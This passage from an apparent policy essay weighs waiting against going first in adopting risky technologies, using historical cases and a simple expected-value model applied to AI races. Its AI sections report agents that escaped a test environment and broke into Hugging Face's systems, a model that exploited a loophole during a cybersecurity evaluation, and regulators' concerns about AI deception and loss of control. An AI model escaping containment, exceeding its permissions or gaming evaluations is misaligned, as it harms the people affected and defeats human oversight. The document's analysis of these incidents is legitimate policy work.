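Even then, the cause was easy to miss. Doctors diagnosed two of the men with cirrhosis of the liver and found the cancer only at autopsy. John Creech, the plant's physician, and Maurice Johnson, the company's medical director, noticed that men with the same rare tumour had worked in the same department. If vinyl chloride had caused a common cancer, probably no one would have noticed four cases.

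Manufacturers had earlier evidence and kept it to themselves. At a 1972 meeting in Washington, European chemical companies told American ones about Italian experiments in which animals developed cancer after breathing vinyl chloride at 250 parts per million, half the level then permitted in American workplaces. PBS's *The Program* reproduces a pledge to hold the information "strictly in confidence". *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) recounts that the following July, industry representatives met officials of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). NIOSH had asked for everything relevant to the hazard, but the representatives didn't mention the result.

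The industry's trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, maintained in a press release that American companies knew of no cancer risk before May 1970, when an Italian doctor publicly reported tumours in rats exposed to a very high dose. That may be true, but more than three and a half years still passed before Goodrich told NIOSH about the deaths on 22 January 1974.

News had therefore been crossing borders for years, but only between companies. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, reports that the Belgian firm Solvay had also told other manufacturers in the 1960s about a painful bone disease among its workers, without telling governments or the public. A chemical company with these contacts was therefore likely to be warned, but a labour ministry was not. A government that relies on its companies' foreign contacts for warnings should ask whether those companies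 would pass on bad news about their own product.

Published warnings failed too. Cesare Maltoni, who ran the Italian experiments, presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, but apparently no regulator noticed. Soviet scientists had reported liver inflammation in 15 of 48 exposed workers as early as 1949, and by 1966 Soviet plants had cut the concentration in the air from about 40 parts per million to between 4 and 15. The Soviet findings didn't concern cancer, but they were a rival's published evidence that the same chemical harmed workers. The legal limit in the United States stayed at 500 parts per million until 1974. The judge who rejected the industry's appeal against a stricter limit said that "nothing was done" despite years of warnings.

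American regulators responded quickly once the deaths became public. They cut the limit to 50 parts per million in April 1974 and then to 1, a standard that took effect a year later. The industry had forecast costs of up to 90 billion dollars, but a later analysis put them at 278 million.

The warning came too late for many workers abroad, because their countries had adopted the same process long before. A registry recorded 103 cases of the cancer among exposed workers in various countries between 1974 and 1983. *Hepatic disease among workers at a vinyl chloride polymerization plant* (1974) reports that seven patients with the cancer at the Louisville plant had been employed for 12 to 28 years before diagnosis. If the delay was similar elsewhere, most of the 103 had breathed the gas well before the warning. A country considering a technology with effects this slow can't wait long enough to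 see them. It would do better to ask for animal experiments, or their equivalent in its field, and to insist on seeing the results.

### What came out after the Hugging Face breach

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can fail much faster than livers do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

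Hugging Face issued the first alert about the breach. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* describes a longer report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet by 26 May, and that some early signs could have prompted an earlier response. The team noticed this eight weeks before OpenAI's first public admission, although the May activity appears to have been separate from the later break-in.

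This was fast compared with 83 days of silence about the Medicare portal. One difference is that Hugging Face had noticed the intruder and said so, whereas the Australian agency had noticed nothing. A victim that can speak for itself makes disclosure much more likely, as the airline passengers did in the Comet case. But when an agent misbehaves inside its developer's own computers and harms nobody else, the developer decides whether anyone hears about it.

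OpenAI has promised to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. That should make disclosure more likely, though the company will decide what counts as unexpected. Armed forces have far stronger reasons to hide their failures, so experience with commercial laboratories is a poor guide to what a follower would hear about weapons.

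The breach also shows how little a follower can learn from products alone. OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released, and the unreleased model carried out most of the breach. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in commercial products, to measure what the models could do. A foreign government that tested only what OpenAI sold would have examined a weaker model under tighter restrictions. Even if it had found no problems, it would have learned little about the next generation, or about a copy that someone else might run without safeguards.

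This gap between laboratory and market can also help a follower. If a developer reports trouble in a model before releasing it, countries with less advanced models have more time to prepare than if the trouble first appeared in a product. Whether they get that time depends almost entirely on disclosure.

A follower also needs to know why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI reported that it had trained the unreleased model to be more persistent than many others and to work more closely with other agents. That is a useful clue for a foreign developer training agents the same way. But it is weaker evidence than the water tank at Farnborough provided, because the model was also more capable and was running without its usual safeguards, and any of these factors might have caused the behavior.

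### Did the warnings reach China?

On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, told reporters in Shanghai that American developers might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. He thought only the American companies might know how advanced their models were. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, but he also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

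Xu's remark reverses the canary comparison, since he would have the miners go deeper to check the canary's warning. He has a point, because engineers without a system similar to the one that failed may struggle to understand the failure or test a remedy. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab accepts his premise. She thinks people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*).

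But a follower can learn from an accident without repeating it. Boeing and Douglas could learn from the airliner crashes over the Mediterranean as long as they had the results from Farnborough and engineers who could use them. Xu also has an interest in the answer, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment for training advanced models. He said the same day that it couldn't make enough to meet demand.

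The premise is only partly right, because some of the risk is already visible at the level Chinese developers have reached. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation by the American company Frontier Security, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The column also mentions a paper co-written by the founder of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, that describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". Qian offers another explanation for why Chinese developers feel the risk less, saying that Chinese researchers lack the American habit of evaluating a system's effects on society.

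Officials in Beijing had heard the warnings. In September 2026 the government published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in English as well as Chinese. In it, regulators describe AI as showing a "self-accelerating trend" and call for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. They also note that AI is increasingly capable of deception, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026).

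The 2025 edition, published before the Hugging Face breach, already contained a more dramatic passage in which the regulator imagined AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humanity for control. Chinese officials had the general idea before the American incidents, so the breach doesn't explain the 2026 wording. The 2026 text shows that they kept the idea under review, which has some value, but it can't show that any particular warning taught them anything.

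Evidence about conduct points mostly the other way. After the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a system that finds security flaws, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August the Chinese developer Z.AI said it had done so. Its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves, the work some American researchers fear most. Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. If Z.AI spends that money, it will have changed its conduct as well as its documents.

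The episode shows that a rival's test reveals both that the technology is dangerous and that it works. A canary's collapse only warned miners of danger, but a government that fears falling behind may respond to evidence that the technology works by speeding up its own program.

Beijing also had a reason to distrust the source of the warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in an essay that also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and urged the United States to keep restricting chip exports. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival. That charge suited Beijing, but it had some basis, since Amodei did want China to stay behind. A follower can reasonably give more weight to admissions that embarrass the source, such as OpenAI's acknowledgement that it missed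 early signs, which is hard to explain as a trick to slow China down.

The Chinese government is also drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which, unlike the framework, would bind companies. That standard could settle whether the warnings changed conduct. It is too early to dismiss the response, since British regulators took more than two years after the last Comet crash to change the rule on fatigue tests, even with a complete explanation of the accident. So far, though, the clearest changes are in what officials have written, and the leading companies have kept up their pace.

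### A rough estimate for AI

From these cases, we can guess q for one danger, AI agents that act outside their permissions, and for a follower some months behind the leader. The harm is likely to appear in time, since it has already appeared in laboratories, so that step might get 0.9. Disclosure might get 0.7, because outsiders often can't see what happens inside a developer's computers. Understanding might get 0.8. Action might get 0.6, because fear of falling behind can lead a country to speed up in response to a warning.

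The product is 0.30, well below the 0.45 that waiting needs in the base example, so waiting would be worth 44, against 50 for going first. A long silence would be only modestly reassuring. The first three steps have a 0.50 chance of all happening, so silence would still leave about a 5 per cent chance of a flaw.

Other people could defend quite different figures, but the calculation shows where effort would help. Raising the chance of action from 0.6 to 0.9 brings q to 0.45, where waiting and going first are about equal. Raising disclosure to 0.9 as well brings q to 0.58 and puts waiting ahead by about 5. Better disclosure depends largely on the rival and on channels for sharing warnings, but a waiting government can improve its own chance of acting by deciding in advance which findings abroad would make it halt a purchase or a training run, and giving someone the authority to order the halt.

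## Compare the cost of delay with what waiting can teach

A warning can arrive in time and still cost too much to wait for. The simple rule gives the largest cost of delay (D) at which waiting still pays:

r·p·L·(q − s) / (1 − p).

In the base example, the break-even is 32 / 0.9, or about 36. It makes sense to calculate this before estimating D, because it shows how accurate the estimate has to be. If every reasonable guess for D lies between 5 and 20, nobody needs a better one. But the break-even changes a lot when the other figures change.

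| Change to the base example | Largest D at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Warnings mostly fail to arrive or to change anything (q = 0.30) | 13 |
| A country that goes first can stop after losing half as much (L = 200) | 18 |
| Some of the harm from the rival's accident spreads (s = 0.28) | 23 |
| A follower that hears a warning can repair the flaw cheaply | 41 |

The figure of 0.30 is the rough estimate reached above for AI agents that exceed their permissions.

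### What goes into D

The cost of delay, D, has three parts: the benefits a country misses while it waits, the position it loses to its rival, and the expense of catching up.

Of the losses from delay, forgone benefits are the easiest to estimate. Suppose a technology is worth 100 in total, spread evenly over the 25 years before something better replaces it. Each year of delay then loses 4, so a four-year wait loses 16. The country still benefits for the other 21 years, which people arguing for haste tend to forget when they quote the technology's whole value.

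Position lost is whatever the rival takes during the wait and keeps afterwards, such as customers, control of a technical standard or influence over third countries. If the position is worth 40 and the rival has a one-in-four chance of keeping it, this adds 10 to the cost of delay. Position lost is the most disputed item for AI, because people disagree widely about what a lead is worth.

A latecomer has to spend money training people and building in a hurry, but it saves money by copying the leader's research and skipping its false starts. If the hurry costs 4 and the copying saves 10, the net cost of catching up is −6, and D is 20, as in the base example.

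At 4 a year, the cost of delay, D, reaches the break-even of 36 after about nine years, but a country may have reason to stop waiting sooner. Another year costs it 3.6 on average (4 in the nine cases out of ten where the technology is sound), while each 0.1 added to q, the chance of a warning, is worth 4. So another year is worthwhile only if it raises q by at least 0.09. Once the country has learned most of what it can from the rival's experience, it should adopt the technology, even if waiting was worthwhile until then.

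### Option value

Economists use the term option value for the value of keeping a decision open until the decision-maker knows more. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes a version called quasi-option value, the value of the information a government gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo, and the government can learn something in the meantime.

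The base example meets all three conditions. A country that adopted late without checking what happened to its rival would expect 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 400 = 32. A country that watches and acts on a warning expects 64, so the option value is 32, well above the average loss of 18 from waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the same rule to companies deciding when to build. They should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

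*Information and the concept of option value* proves that, for an all-or-nothing choice, option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. A government can therefore defend a delay as keeping its options open only if it might learn something that would change what it does.

How easily a country can reverse its decision matters as much. If a country that goes first can stop after losing 200 instead of 400, the break-even falls to 18, and a D of 20 is too high to justify waiting. Renting a system, or trying it in one province, can be better than waiting because it is easy to undo.

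The formula overstates the break-even D for technologies that are too dangerous to adopt first. If L is 1,200, going first is worth −30, so the sensible alternative to waiting is to stay out for good, which is worth 0. The formula gives a break-even D of 107, but late adoption stops being worthwhile once D passes about 73, because the technology's benefit is then smaller than the expected loss from the risk that remains after a rival's test.

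### The Royal Navy lets France go first

In the 1850s Britain had the strongest navy in the world, and the most to lose from a new kind of warship that would make existing ones obsolete. Armoured floating batteries first went into action in October 1855, bombarding a Russian fort at Kinburn on the Black Sea. The next step was an armoured ship that could go to sea. According to Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, Britain "deliberately allowed the French to make the running", because it had a much larger shipbuilding industry and could expect to out-build France if necessary. British designers had drawn up a wooden-hulled ironclad frigate by March 1858, but the government did not want to start an arms race.

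Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for warship design as Surveyor of the Navy, wrote to the Admiralty about the state of the fleet throughout 1858. Hansard records that when Sir Charles Napier asked the Commons for copies of these confidential letters in March 1859, the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir John Pakington, refused and said he had already told the House their substance. Walker's later advice was consistent with a policy of caution, since he regarded ironclads as a special type of ship whose role was still uncertain and did not expect them to replace battleships. But McTavish, in *Building a Warrior*, calls the navy's move from wood to iron "neither inevitable nor deliberately planned".

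France began building the Gloire at Toulon in March 1858, four months after the naval architect Dupuy de Lôme finished the plans, according to Sondhaus's *Ironclad Revolution*. The Gloire, a wooden ship with iron plates, became the world's first seagoing armoured warship in August 1860. Britain ordered the Warrior in May 1859 and completed her in October 1861, fourteen months after the French ship.

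Britain's late start produced a better ship, the Warrior. Iron hulls could carry more armour than wooden ones and didn't rot behind the plates, but only Britain had the industry to choose between the two materials. The Warrior had an iron hull and was much larger and slightly faster than France's Gloire. The Naval Historical Center's *Gloire (Battleship, 1860-1879)* notes that newer ironclads soon outclassed the French ship.

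Each ship took about 29 months from order to completion, so British yards were no faster than French ones, but they could build more ships at once. In early 1861 the British naval attaché in Paris confirmed that France had ordered ten more ironclads, and the naval members of the Admiralty Board feared that the French could command the Channel by the spring of 1862. The Duke of Somerset, by then First Lord, still wanted to see the Warrior tried at sea before he ordered many more like her. As a stopgap he had workmen put armour on five unfinished wooden battleships, whose timber had already seasoned. One of them, the Royal Oak, was ready in 1863, two years before the first of the French ships she was meant to match. By 1864 Britain had regained undisputed superiority at sea.

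Catching up cost the navy little. Lambert estimates that it ordered about four ironclads a year for around £1 million, in place of wooden ships that would have cost at least £600,000. The extra cost, at most about £400,000 a year, was partly offset because ironclads had smaller crews and lasted longer. Waiting also brought better technology. British armour plate was at least 25 per cent stronger than French plate, and by the end of 1863 it was clear that France's existing guns were useless against armour.

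Britain's loss of position was more serious, though temporary. Naval weakness limited what Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, could do about Italy in 1859. In 1860 the French ambassador warned that Britain's dockyards would be destroyed if Britain did not support French policy over what is now Romania. The cabinet then approved a programme of dockyard forts that ministers expected to cost £10 million or more.

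Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, takes a less favourable view of the policy. Private yards struggled with the new ships, and the Warrior cost about a third more per ton than first estimated. Her builders designed her to cross oceans, although the threat was in the Channel, and left her bow and stern unarmoured. Palmerston called her "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". Fuller treats the naval officers' fear of losing the Channel as sincere, whereas Lambert emphasises how Palmerston exploited the alarm to raise money.

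The two accounts differ mainly over how much risk Britain ran, and the absence of a war doesn't settle that. In February 1861 Somerset feared that by the following summer France would have sixteen ironclads to Britain's seven, but France then slowed down. A government that judged D only by what Britain paid would leave out the chance that France would have used its lead.

Britain could also watch its rival closely. It obtained detailed drawings of the new French ships, which France did not try to hide because it wanted them to impress. According to Hansard, members of Parliament debating the French programme in May 1861 could count the armoured frigates and say which were sister ships of the Gloire. Britain therefore had a high q and a low D. It had spare shipyards, a design already prepared and a large wooden fleet to rely on in the meantime. The same delay would have done far more harm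 to a country that lacked these or had to buy its armour plate from France.

### Thalidomide and the price of slow approval

Germans could buy the sedative thalidomide without a prescription from 1957. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined a month earlier. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she asked for more data every sixty days while the company telephoned and visited to press for approval. Merrell had told the doctors testing the drug that they "need not bother much about keeping records", and many had kept none. As a young researcher, Kelsey had also seen that drugs could affect pregnant rabbits differently from other rabbits.

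German reports linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs at the end of November 1961, about fourteen months after Merrell applied. Merrell withdrew its application four months later. By then companies were selling the drug in 46 countries, and it had seriously harmed an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 newborns, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide and birth defects*.

Other countries' experience gives a rough idea of how many American babies were spared by the refusal to license thalidomide. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported at least 56 cases in Canada, which had licensed the drug. The United States had about ten times Canada's population, so the same rate would have meant at least 560 cases. In West Germany, which had less than a third of the American population, more than 2,800 people later received compensation. At that rate, the United States would have had about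 9,000. But the drug was sold in Germany for four years, and Americans would have had it for only about one before the warning, so the number spared is probably closer to the lower estimate.

The refusal didn't keep thalidomide out of the country. While the application was pending, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials, and about 20,000 patients took them. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* counts at least 207 pregnant women among them, seventeen of whom later reported having deformed infants. The exact toll is unknown, and *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, an account by survivors, says there was no way to find all the children.

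For thalidomide itself, D was tiny. Doctors already had other sedatives, so Americans lost very little by doing without this one. The delay looks wise in hindsight partly because almost any delay would have done little harm.

In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that all new drugs were effective as well as safe. Kelsey had already stopped thalidomide under the older law, which let her demand proof of safety. The birth defects this prevented are therefore evidence for careful safety review, but not for everything Congress added afterwards.

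Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the amendments cost. He compared the number of new drugs reaching the American market with the number that earlier trends predicted, and attributed a fall from about 41 a year to 16 to the amendments. He then compared the benefits patients had lost with the money they had saved by not buying useless drugs. He estimated that the losses were much greater, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases. But the number of new drugs fell in other countries too, as *New Drug Approval*, a critique of the FDA, acknowledges. Foreign companies also wanted to sell in America, so American rules may explain part of the decline abroad, but probably not all of it.

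Comparing the United States with Britain avoids some of this difficulty, because it shows where the same drug arrived first. William Wardell and Louis Lasagna, two American drug researchers, counted 180 new drugs introduced in the two countries in the decade from 1962. Only 21 were first available in the United States alone, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*. The count gives a life-saving medicine the same weight as a minor variant of an old one, so it shows that a lag existed but not how much it mattered to patients.

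Beta blockers, a family of heart drugs, are the usual example of a delay that mattered. Econlib, a free-market economics site, reports that they arrived in Europe in 1967 and in the United States in 1976, and cites an estimate that having them sooner would have saved at least 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA held them back mainly because it feared long-term use might cause tumours.

Multiplying 10,000 by nine years would exaggerate the loss. The FDA had approved one beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, though not for the uses that mattered most. Clinical evidence that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks dates only from about 1974, so European patients were not getting the full benefit before then either. Wardell's estimate of 10,000 lives was for practolol, which its British maker had by then withdrawn from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes, so waiting did teach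 something in that case. Even so, if the true figure was 1,000 deaths a year, the deaths would have exceeded the lower estimate of thalidomide births within a year.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, conclude that the 1962 law did more harm than thalidomide. That is plausible, but nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed with much confidence. A narrower criticism is easier to support. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, blamed much of the lag on poor working practices at the FDA and in the industry, according to Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. Delay harms patients as much when an application sits unread as when it is under study, and nobody learns anything from an unread application.

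### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that Kennedy announced the decision within days of receiving a committee's report, and asked Congress for money to "maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft". Officials also worried about prestige, because the Soviet Union was designing its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144.

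Supporters put the cost of delay very high. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, they said that winning the race would bring as many as 50,000 jobs and that losing it would send a fortune in airline spending overseas. There was some evidence for this forecast, since air travellers had moved to faster aircraft whenever they could and airlines ordered 122 of the American planes.

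The American design was larger and faster than its rivals. Boeing's first version had wings that swung back in flight, which proved too heavy and complex. Opponents also objected to the noise, the cost and the possible damage to the atmosphere. President Nixon promised that production would not begin until the builders had satisfied all environmental concerns. This was in effect an argument from option value, since the government would pay for prototypes now and decide about production later. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported that in March 1971 the House voted against the funding by 215 to 204, and the Senate by 51 to 46. An attempt to revive the project failed in May by a wider margin.

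The Europeans and the Soviet Union went ahead with supersonic airliners, but their aircraft didn't dominate the market. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months in 1977 and 1978. Concorde carried them from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France. Pan American gave up its options to buy Concorde in 1973. Airlines with long routes bought large, slower aircraft such as the Boeing 747, which carried far more people for the same fuel, and American companies built most of those.

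One forecast partly came true. The cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State, where Boeing was based. But those jobs were lost because the American project ended, before Concorde had sold any tickets, and *The Space Shuttle Decision* notes that Boeing was also suffering from a general slump in civil aviation.

Concorde's failure is good evidence that losing the race cost the United States little, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if the Americans had stayed in. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over its land, which closed the most valuable inland routes to Concorde. A government with its own supersonic airliner to sell might have written a milder rule. A country with a large market can make winning less valuable by staying out, and so lower its own cost of delay, D, but a small country cannot do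 this.

Congress stopped Boeing's project because many members thought the aircraft a bad use of money, not because they wanted to learn from others. But Europe's experience later gave the United States a free test of the idea. If Concorde had succeeded, Boeing could have started again knowing what worked. Concorde's builders had less room to change course because, according to HistoryNet, in their hurry to be first they had chosen a design that could not grow much in speed or size. Sceptics at the time recalled how Britain had lost the early lead it gained with the Comet.

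### Signs that a forecast is wrong

A high estimate of D deserves extra scrutiny when it comes mainly from people who would build the technology or pay for it with someone else's money. The jobs forecast for the supersonic airliner, for example, came from the project's advocates. The adviser should ask how much the country would lose per year of delay, and for how many years. Someone who can only give the size of the whole market has estimated V, which the rule does not use.

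A commitment that costs the buyer little is weak evidence of demand. Airlines can buy options on an aircraft cheaply to protect themselves against competitors, so Pan American could hold options on Concorde without expecting it to succeed. Trends can also mislead. Passengers had always chosen the faster aircraft, but earlier gains in speed hadn't required them to pay several times as much for a seat. An estimate of the cost of delay is also too high if it leaves out what a follower saves. Britain's iron frigates were better ships partly because Britain had not been first.

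Underestimates are harder to notice, because the people harmed by a delay often don't know it. Newspapers could show the parents of a child harmed by thalidomide, but most men who died of a second heart attack in 1975 had never heard of the drug that might have prevented it, and their families had no reason to complain. A government that measures D by the protests it receives will underestimate it.

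Some estimates of the delay leave out the time between a follower's decision to adopt a technology and its first use. For the Warrior, that took 29 months from the order. A country's ability to catch up can also decline while it waits, as engineers find other work and suppliers close. Britain kept its yards busy with wooden ships that it could later convert, but a country that stops building altogether should assume that catching up will cost more each year.

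A rival may also use a temporary lead. France's advantage in ironclads limited British diplomacy in 1859, when the Gloire was still under construction, but was gone by 1864. To account for temporary losses as well as permanent ones, it helps to list the decisions the country expects to face during the wait and ask which would go differently if the rival were ahead.

Finally, D is probably too low in any plan without an end date. Kelsey could say what data she was missing, and Somerset was waiting for the trials of a particular ship. If officials can't name the result that would end the wait, they can't estimate how long it will last, and every extra year adds to the cost of delay.

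## Estimate what being first in AI is worth

The cost of delay (D) has the same three parts for AI as for ironclads and airliners, and two of them look modest. If AI is worth 100 to a country, spread evenly over 25 years, getting each new system six months late means missing benefits worth 2. A follower may save enough by copying the leader to pay for catching up in a hurry. Most of the disagreement is about the third part, the position a country loses to its rival, because some people think a lead in AI could become permanent.

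Suppose permanent subordination to a rival would be a loss of 500, five times what AI itself is worth to the country. D is then 2 plus 500 times the amount by which waiting raises the chance of that outcome. In the base example, waiting is better if D is below about 36, which holds as long as waiting raises the chance by less than about 7 percentage points. With the lower chance of a warning estimated for AI agents, D has to be below 13, so the limit is just over 2 points.

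Nobody can estimate the chance of permanent subordination that precisely. Someone who thinks waiting adds 1 percentage point to it gets a D of 7 and should wait, while someone who thinks waiting adds 10 points gets a D of 52 and should go first. Much of the argument over an AI race is in effect about how much waiting raises that chance.

### How a lead could become permanent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that being first is worth a great deal. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. But a rival that gets the same system a few months later might undo the advantage, so the argument also needs a reason to expect the lead to last.

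Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that an advantage in chips compounds into a lasting advantage in AI. Developers with more computing power can run more experiments, so they find better training methods and build better models, which then help to design the next generation. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and curb distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

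There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, the estimate covers one company, and well-specified tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which problems to work on. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development.

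A made-up example shows what faster research would do to a lead. Suppose a follower trails by six months, and AI doubles a developer's speed once its models reach a certain level. In the six months before the follower reaches that level, the leader makes a year's progress at the old rate. Then both move at double speed. The gap in capability is now twice as wide, but the follower still reaches each milestone six months after the leader.

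If the follower never gets the boost, the lead keeps growing. After the leader has spent a year at double speed, the follower would need 18 months at the old rate to reach the leader's current position. The case for a permanent lead therefore depends on whether something keeps the follower from getting the boost.

Anthropic says that something is a shortage of chips. It cites an analysis of company plans which found that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, estimates that America has about 16 times as much total AI computing power as China. Anthropic cites a study that expects a ratio of about 11 if the United States tightens its controls. Tighter controls should raise the ratio, so the two estimates can't cover the same things,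 but both imply a large American advantage.

Anthropic sells frontier models (the most capable available) and would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. A high estimate of D from Anthropic therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the jobs forecast for the supersonic airliner. The argument is still worth considering because outsiders can check its claims about chips.

### Why a lead might leak away

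The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. This is a good reply to politicians who compare AI to the race to the Moon, but a weaker one to Anthropic, which also rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

Their argument about copying is a bigger problem for the decisive-lead view. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning at length before it replies. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way. Even when a leader hides its methods, its releases show competitors that an approach is worth pursuing,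 which can save them a lot of searching.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas ideas in AI spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. But AI also depends on chips, so the example of the chip machines partly supports Anthropic's view.

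America's lead depends partly on how well it limits distillation. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China's computing power alone would put it about 13 months behind, yet its best models trail by about six and a half. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap that would otherwise exist between American and Chinese models. If so, a government could lengthen its lead by protecting its models, without developing new ones any faster. That would lower D, because going first would no longer be the only way to avoid falling behind.

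Arbel and Tokson also doubt that AI research will keep accelerating. Returns to extra effort usually diminish, and they expect hardware and electricity to limit progress eventually, which could favour China. Qian, who thought people in American laboratories might see more dangerous things, disagrees about electricity. She argues that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't make up for the advanced chips it lacks. She is closer to Anthropic on this point, but draws a very different conclusion about slowing down.

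The leader does not fully control the pace either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A country that goes faster to extend its lead may gain less than it expects, because its progress also speeds up its rival somewhat.

### What a short lead is for

Even a country that is sure of staying ahead for a year needs a plan for that year. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern challenges supporters of a race to describe their plan. Suppose the United States builds human-level AI first and China, now knowing it is possible, starts a crash programme. The United States could hack Chinese laboratories or threaten air strikes, but both risk war. It could also sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and then watch China catch up, but either would give up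 the lead.

Gwern compares being first in AI with being first to build the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Hitler, and its leaders had no agreed plan for what would follow once that race was over. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. The comparison is strongest against people who treat being first as the whole objective. It is less convincing if superintelligence would quickly produce new weapons and defences, which the atomic bomb could not do.

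Anthropic hopes that democracies would use the time a lead gives them to set rules for AI, and that a large advantage would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing. These aims are reasonable but vague. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why people treat it as more important than manufacturing, energy or alliances. Anthropic says that a state could field a new military capability within weeks, but fielding it is still a long way from making a rival submit.

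The most concrete use of a short lead is defensive. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, its model that finds security flaws, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. A lead of a few months is enough for this, and the repairs remain useful after rivals have similar models. Defensive use also adds to D for a country that relies on its own software, because that software would be exposed if the country waited and a hostile rival got such a model first. Allies with early access get some of the same benefit without being first.

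Permanent dominance would be harder to achieve, because rivals might interfere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI should expect sabotage. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to act rather than be left at that state's mercy, and they add that rivals would also fear the state losing control of its system. Rivals could sabotage the bid without bombing anything, by secretly corrupting the training of the state's models. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and claims that the leading powers are already in it.

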